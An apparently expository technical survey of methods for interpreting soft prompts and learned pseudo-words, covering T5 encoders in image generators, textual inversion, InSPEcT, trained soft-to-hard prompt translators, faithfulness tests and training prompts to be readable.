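Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX contain only T5's encoder, as *Demystifying Flux Architecture* (2025) describes for FLUX, so having T5 does not let them turn their text embeddings back into words. An image generator does not need the decoder, which writes text, and leaving it out removes more than half of T5's 11 billion parameters.

Google's Imagen made T5 popular as a text encoder for image generators. Its paper, *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (2022), compared generators that used CLIP with generators that used T5-XXL. Automatic scores on ordinary photo captions were similar, but human raters preferred T5-XXL in all 11 categories of a harder set of prompts. The advantage came from better encoder states, not from T5's ability to write text.

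Someone could reattach T5's original decoder to its encoder. *Padding Tone* (2025) confirms that Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX keep their text encoders frozen, so T5's encoder still produces the kind of states the decoder learned to use. If the encoder comes from version 1.1, though, that decoder was trained only to fill gaps in text. It would be better to train a decoder to rebuild texts from the frozen encoder's states.

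This would probably work for ordinary prompts. The states keep a separate vector for each token, which makes them much easier to invert than a pooled embedding, and *ctELM* (2026) cites earlier work that recovered text from BERT's token-level states. But the user already has the text of an ordinary prompt. For a pseudo-word, the decoder would write whatever real text its training associates with a similar state. The image generator learned to use the same states separately, from pictures, so a pseudo-word might encode the pattern on a teapot in a way that changes the picture but not the decoder's words.

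A decoder that reads only T5's output would also miss information that the image model adds later. In Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, the image model updates the text states while it generates the picture. *Padding Tone* found that T5 puts almost no information about the prompt into the padding that brings it up to a fixed length, but FLUX's image model writes information into that padding and uses it. Without the padding, FLUX often left out important details.

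Stable Diffusion 3 has three text encoders: T5 and two CLIP models. Esser and colleagues replaced T5's states with zeros and asked people to compare the resulting pictures with those from the full model. The version without T5 won 50% of comparisons on visual quality, 46% on following the prompt and 38% on writing text inside the picture. For many prompts, a perfect reading of T5's states would therefore describe a part of the input that the generator doesn't need.

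*Investigating the Invertibility of Multimodal Latent Spaces* (2025) shows how easily different kinds of embedding get mixed up. It optimised FLUX's text input directly to reproduce a picture, starting from random noise. The input was ten vectors of 4,096 numbers in place of T5's output, plus a pooled vector in place of CLIP's. The paper then used cosine similarity to compare each of the ten vectors with every token in T5's vocabulary.

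The optimised vectors can be compared with T5's token embeddings because both have 4,096 numbers, but the optimised vectors stand in for encoder states. If the tokens' vectors came from the embedding table, the comparison mixes two different spaces. If they came from running each token separately through the encoder, it ignores the effect of neighbouring words. A decoder would at least start from the right kind of vector, but no text had produced these vectors, since the optimisation bypassed T5.

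### Pseudo-words in T5's input space

There is little evidence about pseudo-words for T5. In *BRAT*, Baker (2024) tried textual inversion with T5-Large through an adapter, a ready-made network that converts T5's states into the form an image generator expects. The experiment used three pictures of each of 30 objects and animals. The results below are CLIP similarity scores with Stable Diffusion as the generator.

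| Text encoder | Likeness to the training pictures | Match with the rest of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.780 | 0.203 |
| T5-Large | 0.604 | 0.274 |

The T5 pseudo-words captured less of the object than the CLIP ones did, but the rest of the prompt had more effect. Baker found that the CLIP pseudo-words tended to overfit, and that sometimes the rest of the prompt had no effect at all.

This may be due more to the training settings than to the encoders. Baker used a learning rate of 0.08 for both encoders. In the earlier Hugging Face example, the average length of CLIP's token embeddings corresponds to only about 0.014 per number. Steps of around 0.08 could quickly move a vector far from every word, like the cat toy's vector, which also drowned out the rest of its prompt. The same rate might suit T5, whose embeddings have a different scale.

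Larger T5 encoders were harder to use. Baker also tried the generator PixArt with its own T5 encoder of more than four billion parameters. The pseudo-words failed to capture the objects at all, even with three times as much training and a second, higher learning rate. A 7-billion-parameter Llama encoder failed in the same way. *Memory-Efficient Fine-Tuning Diffusion Transformers via Dynamic Patch Sampling and Block Skipping* (2026) found that the official implementation of textual inversion for FLUX did not give satisfactory results on its own.

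Software support is also mixed. A guide to one set of training scripts, hosted by Mintlify, says the scripts don't support textual inversion for FLUX or Stable Diffusion 3 and recommends LoRA instead. Hugging Face's *[Flux] Add advanced training script + support textual inversion inference* added a script that can learn pseudo-words for FLUX either in CLIP alone or in both CLIP and T5. If they are learned in CLIP alone, T5's decoder would have no learned vector to decode.

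Baker judged the pseudo-words only by the pictures they produced. Nobody seems to have looked up their nearest words in T5's vocabulary or passed their encoder states to a T5 decoder. Both tests would be easy to run, since a T5-Large pseudo-word can work and T5-Large has a public decoder.

### T5Gemma

Newer encoder-decoder models avoid some of T5's problems. In *Encoder-Decoder Gemma*, Zhang, Moiseev and colleagues (2025) built the first T5Gemma models from Gemma 2, a decoder-only language model. They copied its weights into both the encoder and the decoder, removed the causal mask from the encoder, and added layers to the decoder that attend to all the encoder states. They then trained the model further.

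They compared two training tasks. In one, the encoder receives the first half of a text and the decoder writes the second half, much as in LM adaptation. The other, UL2, is a mixture of gap-filling tasks of varying difficulty. After instruction tuning, the model with two billion parameters each in its encoder and decoder averaged 46.4 on a set of mostly generative benchmarks with the continuation task and 42.4 with UL2. On SuperGLUE, which they used to test the quality of the model's internal representations, UL2 scored higher, at 90.5 against 88.3. The model trained on continuation also learned from a larger model's predictions, so the training task may not explain the whole difference.

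Zhang and colleagues trained T5Gemma 2 with UL2. One of UL2's five tasks hides about three quarters of a text in a single stretch, so the decoder had to write long passages as well as short fillers. The model also started from an ordinary language model. For both reasons, it should be less likely than T5 1.1 to respond to a soft prompt by copying its input or writing nothing, but this is a guess, because nobody appears to have repeated the 2021 comparison of training tasks with T5Gemma.

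T5Gemma 2 can also describe vectors that aren't words. A frozen image encoder turns each picture into 256 vectors, which go into the main encoder's input sequence with the token embeddings. The decoder can write a caption for these vectors because Zhang and colleagues trained the model on pictures together with text. To get descriptions of soft prompts in the same way, someone would have to collect many soft prompts and pair each with an accurate description of what it does.

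## Asking a language model to describe a soft prompt

A researcher can pass a soft prompt through a model that generates text and have the model write out what the prompt means, instead of matching its vectors with words. This description, called a verbalisation, can be longer or shorter than the prompt, and no word has to correspond to any one vector.

The simplest way to ask is to put the soft prompt inside a question. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* reports an attempt with the arithmetic prompts whose 40 vectors all had the same nearest token. When the question contained only a prompt's ten vectors, the model answered with fragments of Hebrew, Greek and other scripts. It often named the right operation when two numbers followed the vectors. Given 53 and 93, for example, it replied that the task was to find their sum. In training, the vectors always came directly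 before a list of numbers, so they may have little effect elsewhere.

Even then, a prompt that worked well was not always easy to describe. The prompt for adding one-digit numbers gave the correct sum 96% of the time, but the model wrongly described it as an instruction to continue a sequence more often than it did the other three prompts.

### InSPEcT: copying hidden states into a second prompt

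Ramati, Gottesman and Geva (2025), in *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts*, developed InSPEcT, a method that needs no training beyond that of the soft prompt. It is a variant of the Patchscope, a technique from *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024). A Patchscope takes a hidden state, the vector at one position after a certain layer, and inserts it into a separate run of the model on a text that invites a description. Ghandeharioun and colleagues used it to follow how a model processes the name "Alexander the Great". States from successive layers at the last word produced descriptions of Great Britain, then the Great Depression, and finally Alexander.

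InSPEcT applies this to all the vectors of a soft prompt at once:

1. Run the soft prompt, with its $n$ vectors, through the frozen model and record the hidden state $p_i^{(\ell)}$ at each position $i$ after layer $\ell$.
2. Write a second prompt that describes a few other classification tasks and lists their labels (for instance, identifying an emotion as joy, sadness, anger or fear). End it with $n$ placeholders, each an "x".
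3. Run the model on the second prompt up to layer $\ell^*$, and there replace the placeholders' states with the recorded ones:

$$x_i^{(\ell^*)} \leftarrow p_i^{(\ell)}, \qquad i = 1, \dots, n$$

4. Run the remaining layers and let the model continue the text.

If the model processes the copied states as a task description, it should follow the format of the examples and write a description and a list of labels. Unlike nearest-word projection, this method can pick up information spread over several vectors, because self-attention has already combined them by layer $\ell$. But Ghandeharioun and colleagues warn that the layers after the insertion can add information of their own. A correct description therefore shows that the model could infer the task from the states, but the states may not have contained everything in the description.

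The examples in the second prompt could also influence the answer. To check this, Ramati and colleagues replaced them with an empty text or with "Lorem ipsum dolor sit amet". The model still produced relevant labels, but its output was much messier. Given a soft prompt for AG News and the empty text, it listed all four of the dataset's labels (world, sports, business and technology), along with fashion, travel, gaming and several other topics.

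### How good the descriptions are

Ramati and colleagues used chat versions of Llama with 7, 8 and 70 billion parameters and the same five tasks as Khashabi and colleagues. For each task they trained twelve soft prompts, three at each length of 7, 14, 28 and 56 vectors, and saved copies at intervals during training. They scored each description by the fraction of the task's labels it contained. They also used ROUGE-1, which counts the words a description has in common with the closest of eight to ten correct descriptions.

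The best descriptions contained every label and had ROUGE-1 scores of 0.8 to 0.9. One SST-2 prompt produced "Identify the sentiment of a text: positive or negative", which is exactly the task. Ramati and colleagues left TREC out of their results because the prompts had poor accuracy and the descriptions were also poor.

More accurate prompts generally had better descriptions. Part of this link is unavoidable, since the comparison includes prompts saved early in training, which had learned little to describe. Longer prompts also had better descriptions, perhaps because each vector has to hold less information.

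The scores overstate the descriptions' accuracy. Four graduate students rated 218 descriptions for accuracy on a scale from 1 to 4, and their ratings correlated with ROUGE-1 at 0.66. But of the 36 descriptions with ROUGE-1 scores above 0.8, half received a 2 and only four received a 4. Extra labels also don't lower the score for the share of labels found. Several SST-2 descriptions list "positive, negative, or neutral", although the training data had no neutral label.

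Ramati and colleagues also tried a few accurate descriptions as prompts, though they didn't design InSPEcT for this. Accuracy fell from 90% to 75% on SST-2 and from 96% to 62% on Subj. On AG News, it fell from 95% to 8.4%, well below the 25% expected from guessing among four labels, so the model was probably not answering with a label. The prompt only listed topics, with no instruction to choose one.

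### Finding shortcuts

A prompt's developer already knows its official task, so InSPEcT would be more useful if it revealed something the developer had not intended. Ramati and colleagues tested whether it could on SNLI, a dataset in which the model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Certain words in SNLI occur unusually often with one of the three answers, so a model can do fairly well by relying on them.

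They trained ten soft prompts on SNLI and saved copies of them during eight passes through the data. This time the second prompt asked which features the task used for each label. Words that earlier research had linked to particular answers appeared more often in the descriptions from early in training, while common words and randomly chosen words became rarer.

They then checked whether the prompts relied on these words. If the second sentence follows from the first in 65% of the examples containing "outside", for instance, but the model gives that answer for 70% of them, the bias is 5 percentage points. The bias towards the corresponding answer was usually positive when a description mentioned a suspect word, and around zero on average when it did not.

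This is the best evidence that a verbalisation can reveal something about a soft prompt beyond its official task. Ramati and colleagues' p-value of about $3 \times 10^{-11}$ probably overstates the certainty, since many of the data points come from successive copies of the same ten prompts. They also had a list of suspect words from the start. A developer without one would have to pick out the revealing words from many irrelevant ones.

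The descriptions of SST-5 prompts also hint at a flaw in the prompts. They often mention only "good", "bad" and "neutral", leaving out "great" and "terrible". Prompts with such descriptions did confuse neighbouring grades, labelling 39.8% of "great" reviews as "good". But they correctly labelled 55.4% as "great", so the three-label description is not literally accurate.

### A translator trained on soft prompts

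Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill took the more laborious route in *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*, training a model to describe soft prompts from thousands of examples. The translator starts as a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model for which they trained the soft prompts. It receives the 20 vectors of a soft prompt $P$ as input and learns to generate a description $d$ by minimising

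$$L(\phi) = -\sum_t \log q_\phi\big(d_t \mid d_{<t},\, P\big)$$

Here $q_\phi$ is the translator's probability for the next token, and $\phi$ stands for the small set of LoRA weights that training adjusts.

No collection of soft prompts with descriptions existed, so they built two. For the first, a language model generated 5,500 classification tasks, each with five related labels and 100 sentences per label, and each task's description was just its list of labels. The second used 635 varied tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions, a public collection, with the official instructions as descriptions. They trained a separate translator on each collection.

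On held-out invented tasks, the first translator's descriptions contained 80% of the correct labels on average (recall 0.80). The F1 score, which also penalises wrong labels, was 0.68. The table compares this translator with InSPEcT on these tasks and on five standard ones that were not in the translator's training data.

| Task | Translator, recall | Translator, F1 | InSPEcT, recall | InSPEcT, F1 |
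|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out invented tasks | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0 | 0 |
| SST-2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| SST-5 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Subj | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| AG News | 1.00 | 0.57 | 1.00 | 0.44 |
| TREC | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.16 | 0.18 |

InSPEcT's zeros show how much it depends on the choice of layers. Llama-3.1-8B allows 1,024 combinations of $\ell$ and $\ell^*$, and Kongsomjit and colleagues found that most of them produce nonsense. Finding the best combination for a prompt requires a correct description to compare with, which someone holding an unknown prompt doesn't have. They therefore chose one combination using other invented tasks and applied it to all the held-out ones. With that combination, when given a prompt that sorted sentences by musical instrument, InSPEcT repeated an example from its own second prompt, about telling Shakespeare from Marlowe.

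The translator's recall may overstate how much information it extracts from the vectors. Kongsomjit and colleagues deliberately chose closely related labels for each task, because a translator trained on unrelated labels did worse on the standard tasks. Once the translator had identified "piano" and "violin", it could produce "guitar" and "flute" by association. For the instrument prompt, it output all five correct labels, then added "harp", "cello" and "banjo".

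Kongsomjit and colleagues also found good descriptions of bad prompts, contrary to the pattern Ramati and colleagues reported. With one prompt, the model was right only 41% of the time, yet the translator recovered all five of the prompt's labels, including "pity" and "sorrow". Kongsomjit and colleagues suggest that such a prompt may contain the right instructions, but ones that an 8-billion-parameter model can't carry out. It is also possible that the prompt stored the permitted answers without much information on how to choose between them, as Lester and colleagues suspected of their T5 prompts.

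### Descriptions of more general tasks

The second translator wrote full instructions, which is a harder task. On 96 held-out tasks, its descriptions averaged a ROUGE-L score of 0.238 against the official instructions, compared with 0.143 for InSPEcT. ROUGE-L measures how much of the wording two texts share in the same order, so even at 0.238 most of the wording was different. Many of the translator's descriptions were partly right, a few were essentially correct, and others were far off.

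For an SST-2 prompt, the output correctly began, "Classify each movie review as 'positive' or 'negative' based on its content." For an SST-5 prompt, which also grades film reviews, the same translator described sorting sentences into invitations to join a group, requests to retweet something, and other information. A reader could not tell from the second text alone that it is wrong. The SST-5 vectors apparently did contain usable information, since the first translator recovered all five labels.

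Some errors are harder to notice because most of the description is correct. For a Subj prompt, the translator correctly gave the labels as "subjective" and "objective", but it described the texts as Amazon reviews of food products, when they are actually sentences about films.

Kongsomjit and colleagues then used the descriptions as prompts for the original model and compared its answers with the correct ones, again by ROUGE-L. The soft prompts scored about 0.70 and the translator's descriptions scored 0.22, about 32% of the soft prompts' performance. InSPEcT's descriptions reached 13%. They got 0.22 by generating several descriptions of each prompt with the translator and choosing the one that worked best on training examples. A single description scored 0.18, about a quarter of the soft prompts' performance.

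The official instructions scored only 0.236 on the tasks used for training, so even a perfect copy of them would probably not have kept much more than a third. Many of these tasks require an answer in an exact form. A soft prompt can encode that form after training on hundreds of examples, but an instruction may not specify it. The 32% is therefore a poor measure of how well the translator interpreted the soft prompts. The descriptions are still relevant to the tasks, since 84% of them worked at least as well as a generic request to predict the output.

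### Any generating decoder will do

Both methods use Llama, a decoder-only model, so neither needs a separate encoder like T5's. Verbalisation therefore depends on having a decoder that can generate text and use the vectors.

The decoder can be a different model from the one that produced the vectors. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) trained T5-Base and Llama separately to reconstruct a text from a single hidden state of Llama. They then had Llama answer factual questions from the reconstructed texts. Across six kinds of question, the answers were correct 8% to 42% of the time with T5's reconstructions and 9% to 31% with Llama's.

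A decoder from another model can also fail badly. Li and colleagues trained Ministral, a model of similar size, to answer questions directly from Llama's hidden states, and it got at most 20% right on any kind of question. Llama, trained in the same way, got 41% to 84%. In principle, someone could train a language model to describe CoOp prompts even though CLIP has no decoder, but these results suggest that doing so might need a lot of training data.

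### Why a translator can miss a side effect

A translator learns to write the official description of the task, which is not necessarily a description of the prompt. Suppose two soft prompts, $P_1$ and $P_2$, come from the same hiring task, and only $P_2$ has the hidden bias that worried Khashabi and colleagues. Training pairs both with the same description $d$, so the loss is lowest when

$$q_\phi(d \mid P_1) = q_\phi(d \mid P_2) = 1$$

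Training rewards the translator for ignoring the difference between the prompts. It might still mention the side effect if some of its other training tasks had similar rules in their official instructions, but the loss doesn't encourage this. Kongsomjit and colleagues acknowledge that their translator learns what the task is, not how the prompt solves it. They propose training on tasks composed of known sub-tasks, so that the descriptions can include the steps. This would help the translator describe steps the researchers had built in, but not a shortcut that nobody had labelled.

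InSPEcT doesn't have this problem, because it has no training target. But with both methods, a language model can fill gaps in a description from its own knowledge. Li and colleagues showed this by training a Llama model on biographies of invented people, which included their favourite foods and sports. Other copies of Llama, which had not been trained on the biographies, had to report these facts from the trained model's hidden states. They got none right, whether they used Patchscopes or a trained method called LIT.

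When Li and colleagues reversed the roles, so that only the describing model had the facts, LIT reported them 12% to 45% of the time. A faithful description would have contained none of them. Some of these answers were correct by chance, since each question had at most ten possible answers, but chance does not easily explain the higher scores.

The same could happen with soft prompts. Llama's training data probably included many descriptions of sentiment classification, so a hint of film reviews may be enough for it to write "positive or negative". The extra "neutral" in InSPEcT's descriptions and the food products in the translator's look like details added in this way.

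### Testing whether a description is faithful

The most direct way to test a translator is to use soft prompts with known side effects. A researcher could train many pairs of soft prompts, each pair on the same task, and train one prompt in each pair to also follow a hidden rule, such as labelling as negative every review that mentions a certain actor. Someone who doesn't know which prompts have a hidden rule then reads the translator's descriptions and tries to identify them. The rules should be arbitrary enough that a language model could not guess them from the task. The unaltered prompts show how often the translator describes a rule that isn't there.

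A description also needs to be compared with what the model would have written without the soft prompt. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* includes this control. Given soft prompts for finding objects in pictures, the model described the objects in the training pictures, and a second step condensed the descriptions into written instructions. Used without the soft prompts, these instructions scored 12.5, against 14.7 for the soft prompts at their best. The same procedure with no soft prompt at any stage scored 12.2, so almost all of the instructions' score came from the procedure. The soft prompts improved the instructions on ten datasets and made them worse on the other ten.

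Another approach is to replace the vectors with the description and see whether the model behaves the same way. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, call this plug-in evaluation. They taught a small Gemma model seven pseudo-words, each for a kind of answer, such as a short or a flattering one, and then asked the model what the words meant. Using the words in prompts closed 92% of the gap between the model's usual answers and the desired ones, and using the model's descriptions instead closed 83%.

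A text can pass this test and still mislead people. Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for the word that produced single-sentence answers. Asking for "a lack answer" reduced the average length from 42.9 sentences to 15.8 and also shortened the answers of a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms. An accurate text can also fail the test, as the list of AG News topics shows.

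Plug-in evaluation can miss side effects too if it only measures accuracy on the official task. A stricter version would look at the inputs on which the soft prompt departs from the official instructions. Let $f_P(x)$, $f_d(x)$ and $f_0(x)$ be the model's answers to an input $x$ with the soft prompt, with its description, and with the official instructions. The score is then

$$A = \Pr\big(f_d(x) = f_P(x)\ \big|\ f_P(x) \neq f_0(x)\big)$$

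A translator that always returns the official instructions scores exactly 0, however accurate those instructions are. A high score means the description reproduces the prompt's peculiarities, including its mistakes. Some test inputs must trigger the side effect, which is difficult to ensure if nobody suspects it.

Generating several descriptions of the same prompt takes little compute and catches some errors. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) studied models that are trained to answer questions about hidden states and often invent details. On a test with a secret word, a single answer was right 46.6% of the time. Among cases where at least eight of ten answers agreed, 94.3% were right, but these made up less than a fifth of all cases. Agreement helps less against errors that come from training. If a translator has learned to leave out side effects,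 all ten descriptions will leave them out.

Changing what the translator learns could address the omission itself. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) jointly train one model to describe a hidden state in words and another to rebuild the state from that description alone. The training needs no official descriptions, and leaving out something important makes the rebuilt state less accurate.

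The descriptions still need interpretation. The Alignment Forum post *how robust are natural language autoencoders* points out that implausibility alone doesn't rule out a description as an account of the model's computation, even if the description is about dogs and the text is a baking recipe.

Applying this to soft prompts would require training that compares what the original and rebuilt prompts make the model do, not just the distance between their vectors. A rebuilt vector could be very close to the original and still lack the small shift that gives the prompt its effect, like the one that made "strawberry" produce a sombrero.

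## Training prompts so that they can be read

The methods described so far interpret a prompt after training. A researcher can also change the training so that it produces a prompt people can read. The usual losses don't reward readability, and adding a term that does might lower performance on the task.

### Rewarding natural text

In *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts*, Patel, Wang and colleagues require a readable prompt to be faithful, meaning its nearest words capture what the vectors do, and scrutable, meaning a person can make sense of those words.

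They propose three ways to measure faithfulness: the distance between the vectors and their nearest tokens, the difference between the model's outputs when given the vectors and when given the tokens, and the difference in task performance between the two. Distance is a poor measure, because Khashabi and colleagues trained prompts that stayed close to their nearest words but made the model do a different task from the one those words described.

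For scrutability, Patel and colleagues use perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model (here GPT2-XL):

$$\text{perplexity}(w_1,\dots,w_n) = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(w_i \mid w_{<i})\Big)$$

Ordinary English has lower perplexity than random tokens. Patel and colleagues wanted to add perplexity to the task loss. They chose two methods that search for hard prompts, because a prompt made of real tokens is its own nearest text, so it automatically meets the first requirement.

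The first method, PEZ, failed before the penalty could be added. On BoolQ with T5-small, it reached 38% accuracy, the same as no prompt at all, while the best soft prompts reached 62%. Even that score may mean little, because about 62% of BoolQ's questions have the answer "yes", so a prompt that always produced "yes" would match it. The words nearest to the vectors in the 100-vector soft prompts are consistent with this explanation, since "yes" appears repeatedly and "no" is rare. Many of the nearest words are Romanian (T5's training included translation into Romanian).

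The second method, RLPrompt, uses reinforcement learning to train a small network that writes prompts for a frozen model. Patel and colleagues used DistilGPT2 as the frozen model and rewarded the network for accuracy on film reviews (SST-2) and for low perplexity.

| Tokens | Weight on low perplexity | Accuracy (%) | Example of a prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 81 | Role Owner Media Widget profoundly |
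| 5 | 0.01 | 71 | Buffer Response Pattern Cache absolutely |
| 5 | No reward for accuracy | 50 | Site Style Set Style : |
| 15 | 0 | 78 | Platform Offline Remote Student Station … |
| 15 | 0.01 | 69 | Site Site Site Manager Manager Manager … |
| 15 | No reward for accuracy | 50 | Options Info Info Info … |

The penalty lowered accuracy by nine or ten points, and the prompts were still unreadable. They contained more common English words, but most were about computers, which have nothing to do with films. The prompts also repeated words, because repetition lowers perplexity without adding meaning. After several copies of "Manager", for example, another is easy to predict.

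Patel and colleagues also tested the penalty on rewriting Yelp reviews in a different style. It lowered the content-preservation score by only about 10%, and words such as "description" replaced fragments such as "Ggrated", though the words still did not form phrases. With a perplexity weight of 1, the task had no effect on training.

Patel and colleagues conclude that there is a fundamental trade-off between interpretability and performance, but their results support a narrower claim, because they applied the perplexity penalty only to hard prompts and nonsense can satisfy it. Perplexity is also easier to use during the search than as a penalty on its results. When Kim and colleagues used a language model to propose each next word and CLIP to choose among the proposals, the prompts were fluent and lost only a little picture similarity.

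### Pseudo-words that work in a sentence

Some work on CLIP aims only to learn a pseudo-word that combines well with ordinary words. *Zero-Shot Composed Image Retrieval with Textual Inversion* (Baldrati, Agnolucci and colleagues, 2023) uses such pseudo-words to search for images when the query is a picture and a requested change. Given a photo of a dog and the text "is playing with a red ball", the method learns a pseudo-word $S_*$ for the photo, then searches for the pictures that best match "a photo of $S_*$ that is playing with a red ball".

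The obvious loss is $1-\cos(f(T), g(x))$, where $f(T)$ is CLIP's embedding of a short template such as "a photo of $S_*$" and $g(x)$ is its embedding of the photo. Baldrati and colleagues found that this loss alone pushes the pseudo-word into sparse regions of the embedding space, unlike those used in CLIP's training. The pseudo-word then represents the photo but does not combine well with other words. The loss does not reward combining well, because the templates contain no other information that the pooled embedding has to preserve.

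Their method, SEARLE, therefore adds a second term. CLIP picks class names that fit the photo from a list of about 20,000. A small GPT model turns each into a longer phrase, such as "a photo of dog that was taken by his owner". If $\hat T$ is this phrase and $\hat T_*$ is the same phrase with $S_*$ in place of "dog", the term is

$$L_{\text{GPT}} = 1-\cos\big(f(\hat T),\, f(\hat T_*)\big)$$

This term compares the embeddings of whole sentences rather than the input vectors, so the pseudo-word has to act like "dog" in a sentence but doesn't have to be near "dog" in the embedding table.

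Baldrati and colleagues tested which part of the term matters on CIRR, a collection of such queries. Without the term, the correct picture came first for 19.30% of queries. This rose to 21.09% with a short template containing a random word in place of the class name, 21.63% with the right class name, and 23.54% with the full GPT phrases. Using the right word instead of a random one added about half a point, and using the longer sentences added almost two more. The pseudo-word seems to benefit more from training in varied sentences than from being close in meaning to a particular word. Similarly, Trabucco and colleagues found that which word a learned vector stayed near made no measurable difference.

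SEARLE produces a better-behaved vector, but no readable text. Replacing the pseudo-word with an automatic caption of the photo would make the query readable, and Baldrati and colleagues tried this. On FashionIQ, a set of clothing searches, the correct picture was among the first ten results for 22.44% of queries with optimised pseudo-words, 18.70% with the requested change alone, and 13.98% with captions. Adding a caption therefore gave worse results than leaving out the photo entirely. On a dataset of everyday scenes, captions helped, though less than pseudo-words. Nobody had optimised the captions for searching, so better wording might narrow the gap.

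Agnolucci, Baldrati and colleagues (2024), in *iSEARLE*, also limit the length of the vectors. For a network that predicts pseudo-words from pictures, they add the average squared length of its outputs to the loss:

$$L_{\text{pen}} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\|v_i\|^2$$

This discourages very long vectors, like the one for the cat toy that overpowered the rest of its prompt. But it pulls every vector towards zero rather than towards a word, so it doesn't make them easier to read.

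### One readable position, and a fixed basis

Ghosal, Basu and colleagues (2024), in *IntCoOp*, try to make one position in a CoOp-style prompt correspond to a real word. A model that answers questions about pictures, BLIP-2, labels each training picture with an attribute, such as "green" for a tree frog. A small network then learns to predict the attribute's token embedding from the picture $x$, and the prediction $a(x)$ goes in front of the class name:

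$$t_i(x) = [h_1][h_2][h_3][h_4][a(x)][\text{CLASS}_i]$$

The loss includes the squared distance between $a(x)$ and the attribute's embedding. The other four vectors also depend on the picture, but no term in the loss brings them closer to word embeddings, so at best a reader would get four unknown words followed by "green tree frog".

Ghosal and colleagues found high cosine similarity between the predicted embeddings and those of BLIP-2's attributes. This does not show that the position is readable, because an embedding can be similar to "green" and still be closer to another colour. Looking up the nearest word would show whether this happens. Even a correct word would only describe the picture. A reader would learn that the frog is green, but not how the prompt helps CLIP separate tree frogs from other frogs.

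Including the attribute did not reduce accuracy. Across ten datasets, IntCoOp's harmonic mean of accuracy on training classes and new classes was 80.75%, compared with 73.40% for CoOp. IntCoOp also adds learned vectors to the image encoder and a penalty that keeps its text embeddings close to those of handwritten prompts, so the attribute may account for only part of the gain.

When Ghosal and colleagues trained IntCoOp with wrong attributes, such as "green" for a cheese pizza, its score on ImageNet fell from 74.29% to 63.27%, below the 70.22% that CLIP reaches with handwritten prompts. But Khashabi and colleagues' prompts lost little accuracy when pulled towards irrelevant text. The methods differ in many ways, but one difference is that Khashabi and colleagues constrained only the input vectors, while in IntCoOp the attribute also appears in the handwritten prompts that the text encoder's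 output has to match. If this difference explains the larger drop, a false reading reduces accuracy much more when the output is constrained than when only the input is.

In the "fixed-token bases" of Tonoy and colleagues' 2026 paper, only the mixing weights are fixed, which are the matrix $B$ in the product $P = BA$ described earlier. The four vectors in $A$ are learned and need not resemble words, so the prompts are not built from a fixed set of words, as the paper's title might suggest. With four training pictures per class and both matrices learned, the factorised prompts generalised better than ordinary CoOp, averaging 69.29% accuracy on new classes compared with 63.49%. Tonoy and colleagues did not test whether anyone could read the prompts, and the method produces no text.

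One of their control experiments comes closer to building prompts from fixed words. They fixed $A$ to four random vectors and learned only the mixing weights in $B$. Average accuracy was 78.10%, compared with 88.93% when they fixed $B$ at random and learned $A$. The eleven-point gap suggests that a few fixed vectors are not enough. It doesn't measure how much accuracy would be lost by using words, because four real word embeddings might do better than four random vectors, and a larger set would give training more vectors to combine.

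### Vectors trained inside an instruction

CLIP cannot write text, so none of these methods can describe a prompt. In the blog post *Contextualized soft prompts are interpretable* (2026), Maher tested whether training a soft prompt in sentences also helps a language model describe it. Maher used the 4-billion-parameter chat version of Gemma 3 and gave each prompt four vectors.

The first target was the written instruction "Be concise". Maher trained the soft prompt to make Gemma's predictions match those it makes when given that instruction, so the correct description was known from the start. One version went in front of the user's message, as in ordinary prompt tuning. The other filled the blank in frames such as "Be ___.", "Act ___." and "You should ___.". The frame changed from one training step to the next so that the vectors would not work in only one frame.

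The framed prompt closed 99% of the gap in KL divergence, and the ordinary one closed 97%. The two prompts differed much more when Maher asked Gemma what they meant. One answer for the ordinary prompt mentioned summarising the instruction concisely, but others were "Rewrite." and a request to continue the text. Gemma's answers for the framed prompt were all right, and one was "Be concise."

A second target was the instruction to respond in Spanish. When asked about the ordinary prompt, Gemma replied in Spanish, following the instruction instead of describing it. With the framed prompt, it answered in English, "Please respond in Spanish."

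Maher then compared what happens inside the model, using sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild a language model's internal vectors from a large set of features, using only a few at a time. For an internal vector $x$, it computes

$$x \approx \hat x = b + \sum_{j} z_j d_j, \qquad z_j \ge 0, \text{ with most } z_j = 0$$

Each $d_j$ is the direction for one feature, $z_j$ is how strongly that feature is active, and $b$ is a fixed offset. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most. Because the autoencoder learned from ordinary text, a large difference between $x$ and $\hat x$ suggests that $x$ is off-distribution.

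At layer 17, in the middle of the network, the error for the ordinary "Be concise" prompt was about 50 times as high as for random real tokens. For the framed prompt, it fell towards the level of real tokens. The framed prompts also shared more active features with the targets.

| Target | Gap closed, ordinary prompt | Gap closed, framed prompt | Features active for the target | Shared by the ordinary prompt | Shared by the framed prompt |
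|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Be concise" | 97% | 99% | 532 | 5 | 36 |
| Respond in Spanish | not given | not given | 210 | 10 | 27 |
| Literary narrator | 76% | 66% | 3,579 | 21 | 73 |

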